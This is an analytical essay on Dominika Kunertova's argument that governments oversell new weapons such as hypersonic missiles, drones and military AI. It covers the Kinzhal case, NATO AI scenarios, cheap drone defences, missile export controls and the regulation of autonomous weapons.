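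In November 2025 Black still described AI as in the "early stages" of helping drone operators on both sides. By mid-2026 Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute was writing about "hyperwar", a form of conflict that combines AI, autonomous systems, sensors and software. Kasapoglu agrees with Kunertova that uncrewed systems do not replace soldiers. An army could fight a hyperwar while people piloted most of its drones, if software found the targets and passed them on quickly.

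The Institute for the Study of War found that neither side used AI drones at scale, but this finding holds only for June 2025. Fibre-optic drones went from a novelty to a priority for both armies in about a year. Tracking software could spread even faster once it works well enough, because an army can copy it on to any drone with a suitable camera and processor.

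## Why does she think new weapons are oversold, and what should governments do about it?

Kunertova thinks new weapons are oversold partly because governments gain from exaggerating them. Her fellowship project at the Belfer Center examined how various actors use technology hype as a deliberate foreign policy strategy. She says in the abstract of her seminar at the Harvard Kennedy School on 4 December 2025 that AI, hypersonic weapons, autonomous systems, quantum sensors and space technology are often called revolutionary without rigorous analysis to support the claim.

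### Weapons that work by announcement

The abstract uses the terms "press-released" and "status-faking". A "press-released" weapon works mainly by being announced. Kunertova had already used the phrase in *Les nouvelles armes hypersoniques* (2023) for weapons with a fearsome reputation and little proven military use. "Status-faking" instruments seem to be weapons that a government shows off to claim a rank its armed forces have not earned. This definition is inferred from the same article, where she writes that states use the reputation of hypersonic weapons to remind others that they are great powers.

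She argues that such weapons may contribute to a "technology-driven security spiral". The idea resembles the security dilemma, an old concept in international relations in which one state arms itself to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both end up worse off. Kunertova made the connection in the title of a paper she gave at West Point in February 2023, *Whose Military Revolution? Emerging Tech Hype and Security Dilemmas*. When hype drives the spiral, a rival can react to claims about a weapon before the weapon works.

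### The hypersonic case

Her most detailed example is hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. She wrote a chapter on them for *Strategic Trends 2022*, an annual volume from the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, and returned to them in the 2023 article.

America's Minuteman III, a ballistic missile in service since 1970, already reaches 23 times the speed of sound. Newer hypersonic weapons are meant to fly that fast inside the atmosphere while changing course, so that the defender cannot tell where they are heading. Air friction can then melt the vehicle, upset its navigation or make it hot enough for infrared sensors to follow. Kunertova cites computer models in which hypersonic gliders did no better than existing ballistic missiles in speed and range. Since no country can stop a mass attack by those older missiles, she expects the new ones to matter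 mainly at shorter distances, for instance against ships.

In March 2022 Russia announced the first use of a hypersonic weapon in war, a Kinzhal missile fired at an ammunition store in Ukraine. Kunertova calls the Kinzhal essentially a propaganda weapon. It is a modified Iskander-M ballistic missile that a MiG-31 jet launches from high altitude, and she found no documented evidence that it is exceptionally manoeuvrable. Pappalardo, writing in *Air & Space Operations Review*, also concluded that Russia stressed the word "hypersonic" to intimidate NATO and gained no significant advantage from the missile. Kunertova and Herzog note that by May 2023 Ukraine had reported shooting down seven Kinzhals with the American Patriot system. These interceptions refute the claim that nothing can stop a Kinzhal, but they do not show how many got through.

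Her 2023 article contains most of the steps of a spiral:

1. **Claim:** Russia reportedly deployed the Kinzhal in 2017 and the Avangard glider in 2019, and China declared its DF-17 operational in 2020.
2. **Belief:** Americans came to think that their country was falling behind.
3. **Spending:** The American budget for hypersonic research rose from a few hundred million dollars to more than $4 billion in 2023.
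4. **Response:** Russia and China see the American money as a new threat and answer with more weapons and more claims.

The fourth step is a reconstruction, because a spiral needs it but Kunertova does not document it in the article. In her account, Russia wants to get past American missile defences, and China fears an American first strike on its nuclear forces. Neither motive depends on what Washington says about its own hypersonic weapons.

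The third step is also less certain than it looks. Kunertova attributes the higher budget to a perception of lagging behind, not to a real gap in military capability. But she also says it was a reaction to Russian and Chinese progress, and if some of that progress was real, part of the increase would have happened without any exaggeration. Carrie Lee's *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) supports her on the misperception, calling concern about a hypersonic gap misplaced. Showing that hype caused the increase would require evidence of what American officials believed when they set the budget and where those beliefs came from.

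Kaushal (2025), in *The Operational and Strategic Ramifications of Hypersonic Weapons*, argues that these weapons can be important without being unique. He places them in a wider group of weapons that exploit gaps between existing air and missile defences and leave defenders less time to react. Kunertova partly agrees. She argues that the hype about speed hides a growing range of manoeuvrable missiles, and she wants NATO to build defences against all of them. She accepts that hypersonic weapons can be dangerous but objects to calling them "revolutionary".

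### Do governments exaggerate on purpose?

Kunertova writes that great powers "deliberately exaggerate" what their unfinished weapons can do (in French, "exagèrent délibérément"). *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives less calculating explanations for American overconfidence: cognitive bias, the military's "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and programme managers who misrepresent their projects to get money. The managers' misrepresentation is also deliberate, but it is aimed at a budget committee at home rather than a foreign rival.

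A government that is bluffing should be more modest in its internal assessments than in its press releases, while a sincerely optimistic one would be wrong in both. The Russian evidence is mixed. Kunertova and Herzog suggest that exotic weapons may have given the Kremlin a false sense of superiority before it invaded Ukraine. If so, Russia's leaders believed some of their own publicity, which is hard to reconcile with a purely deliberate strategy.

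*Strategic Trends 2022* describes the "hype cycle", a popular five-stage model in which enthusiasm for a technology peaks, collapses when its limits become obvious, and then settles as people learn what it is good for. The security spiral is a more pessimistic idea, because a rival may already have built a weapon in response by the time enthusiasm collapses, and that weapon will still exist afterwards.

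### The same argument about AI

Kunertova (2026) applies the argument to military AI in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report she published with the Atlantic Council in March 2026. The report, which comes from a separate study funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, sorts possible futures by whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

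| | Threat perception stays about the same | Threat perception gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| **AI brings a real advantage** | Guarded opportunism | Brave new world |
| **AI brings no decisive advantage** | AI fatigue | Minority report |

In the "Minority report" future, hype drives strategy. Governments join the AI race out of fear of missing out, and leaders rush autonomous prototypes into service before safety checks are finished. A nuclear-armed state might mistake an ordinary exercise for the start of a machine-speed attack. The danger in this scenario comes from leaders believing that autonomous weapons are unstoppable, whether or not they are.

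Kunertova considers guarded opportunism the most plausible future, and in that scenario AI does transform military affairs. Her complaint about hype is therefore compatible with high expectations of military AI.

### How drones were oversold

Drones fit the theory less well than the Kinzhal does, because the strikes that made them famous really happened. In her 2023 *Bulletin* article, Kunertova describes the war in Ukraine as a public relations campaign for armed drones and loitering munitions. The Bayraktar TB2 had already become "an export hit" after Nagorno-Karabakh, and demand rose again, especially in countries that had been largely unable to buy from the United States or Israel. The war also showcased Iran's drones. Germany, which had long argued over whether to arm drones, decided in 2022 to arm its Israeli-made Herons.

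Kunertova contrasts the high visibility of drones that drop bombs with the "near invisibility" of supporting work such as scouting. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), Cameron Tracy describes war as a contest between technological systems that include the soldiers. On that view, a strike video shows only the last few seconds of what the system did.

Kunertova uses "hype" for two different mistakes. It was doubtful whether the Kinzhal had its advertised property, and a good test of the missile could settle that. The TB2 performed as advertised in 2020, but a buyer without Azerbaijan's control of the air could not count on the same results. The buyer would have to study the war to see this, because testing the aircraft would not reveal it.

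Kunertova and Herzog add that talk of a drone revolution drew attention away from Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells. This criticism is only partly fair, because they also say in the same paper that FPV drones were thought to help close the firepower gap the shortage had created. The interest in drones was therefore partly a response to the shortage.

### Cheap defences first

Her first piece of practical advice is therefore to build effective, affordable defences against the drones already in use. In 2023 she observed that armed forces were musing about AI-enabled swarms while they still lacked effective defences against existing drones. A good defence, she wrote, has to be cheaper than its target. She put the price of a Shahed at $20,000, so a $2 million interceptor missile costs as much as a hundred of them. She suggested anti-aircraft guns with compact radars and lasers for detection.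 Ukraine has since met her cost condition with a different defence, the Sting interceptor drone.

By 2026 Kunertova was recommending several layers of defence: passive radars that run continuously, electronic warfare, directed-energy weapons and short-range defences around important sites. Directed-energy weapons include high-power microwaves, which can disable the electronics of many drones in an area, and lasers, which burn one target at a time. Both cost little per shot, but they need a lot of power and have a short range, and rain or fog can weaken the beam.

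Layered defences matter because what works against today's drones may not work against tomorrow's. Kunertova now writes that jamming can work on autonomous drones only if they communicate with each other, which corrects her earlier claim that AI-enabled swarms are immune to it. Guns and microwaves can work whether or not a drone uses a radio link, so an army that bought them now would be less exposed if swarms became common than one that bought only jammers.

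### Export rules written for missiles

Her second recommendation concerns exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among supplier countries, puts its strictest limits on missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Kunertova points out that most armed drones in Ukraine fall outside those limits. A Shahed flies more than six times that distance but carries a tenth of the load, and an FPV drone falls far short of both thresholds. Drones that reach 300 km with a smaller load are subject to looser rules, which let each government decide on exports case by case.

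Lower thresholds alone would not achieve much. Iran is not a member of the regime, so no change to the regime's limits would have bound it when it sold Shaheds to Russia. Many drone parts are also civilian. Investigators found an Austrian engine for small civil aircraft in an Iranian Mohajer-6 that Ukraine had shot down. Kunertova explains that customs officers can check whether goods match their paperwork, but not where they will end up or what the buyer will do with them. Local workshops that assemble drones from commercial parts are even harder to control.

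Hypersonic gliders are an easier case because they need a large rocket to launch them. Kunertova therefore expects them to spread only to countries that already have ballistic missiles, and she wants the same regime to update its rules for gliders. For AI, she recommends tighter export controls on critical components, a trusted group of suppliers and a code of conduct for technology companies. She does not say which components to control. Choosing them is difficult for drones, because a camera or processor good enough for terminal guidance is also good enough for many civilian products.

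### Less hype, but also less openness?

To counter hype, Kunertova wants commanders, politicians and the public to understand what AI models can and cannot do, which she calls "an instrument of restraint". She argues that commanders should judge an AI system by its military effect, such as how well it matches weapons to targets, rather than by abstract benchmarks. She also calls for transparent measures of how ready a country's military AI is.

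Another of her recommendations is in tension with this one. She advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity", which means displaying resilience while hiding how its most sensitive AI systems work. Yet in her own "Minority report" scenario, unequal information makes the fear worse. A rival that cannot see inside NATO's systems may assume they are better than they are. NATO could publish how reliable its systems are and still keep their designs secret, but she does not explain what it should disclose and what it should hide.

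Kaufmann, Hedgecock and colleagues, three American officers and a West Point cadet, go further in a 2023 essay, advising policymakers to use hype strategically because displays of advanced technology can bring political, propaganda and security benefits. Part of their disagreement with Kunertova is over what "hype" means. They use the word for the effects of displaying technology, which would include an honest demonstration, while Kunertova objects to exaggeration. She does not object to showing strength, since she wants NATO to demonstrate its resilience.

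Her case is stronger when the display is exaggerated. A bluff deters a rival only if the rival believes it, and a rival who believes it has a reason to spend more on weapons. A bluff can also fail in public, as Russia found when an air defence system designed in the Cold War shot down its "unstoppable" missile. Still, nobody has measured how well such claims deter rivals before they are exposed, so the advice to use hype could be right in a short crisis even if it is wrong over ten years.

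### Is rarity a reason to wait with regulation?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can accept everything Kunertova says about hype and still want rules now. Once armies have bought a weapon and built their plans around it, they are reluctant to give it up. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Reinhold writes in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* that armed forces adopt commercial AI so quickly that it escapes traditional methods of assessing technology. Regulators who wait for proof that autonomous weapons are common may therefore act too late.

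Kunertova does not treat scarcity as a reason for delay, so this argument, though a good one against anyone who does, does not apply to her. In her 2026 report, she takes no position on a treaty. She asks for clear rules of engagement for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that respond to attacks, and for safety and ethical standards that bind the companies supplying them. She also wants allies to decide in advance who may order a response when there is little time. These are rules for using such weapons, and they leave open whether some should be banned.

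Her work on hype is still relevant to a treaty. A government that believes its rival already has unstoppable autonomous weapons is unlikely to accept limits on its own weapons, so sober assessments could make an agreement easier to reach. They could also change what the agreement covers. Kunertova cites reports that Israel used the AI systems Gospel and Lavender to support targeting in Gaza. A treaty limited to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves could leave out software that suggests targets to a person, even if that person has only seconds to decide.
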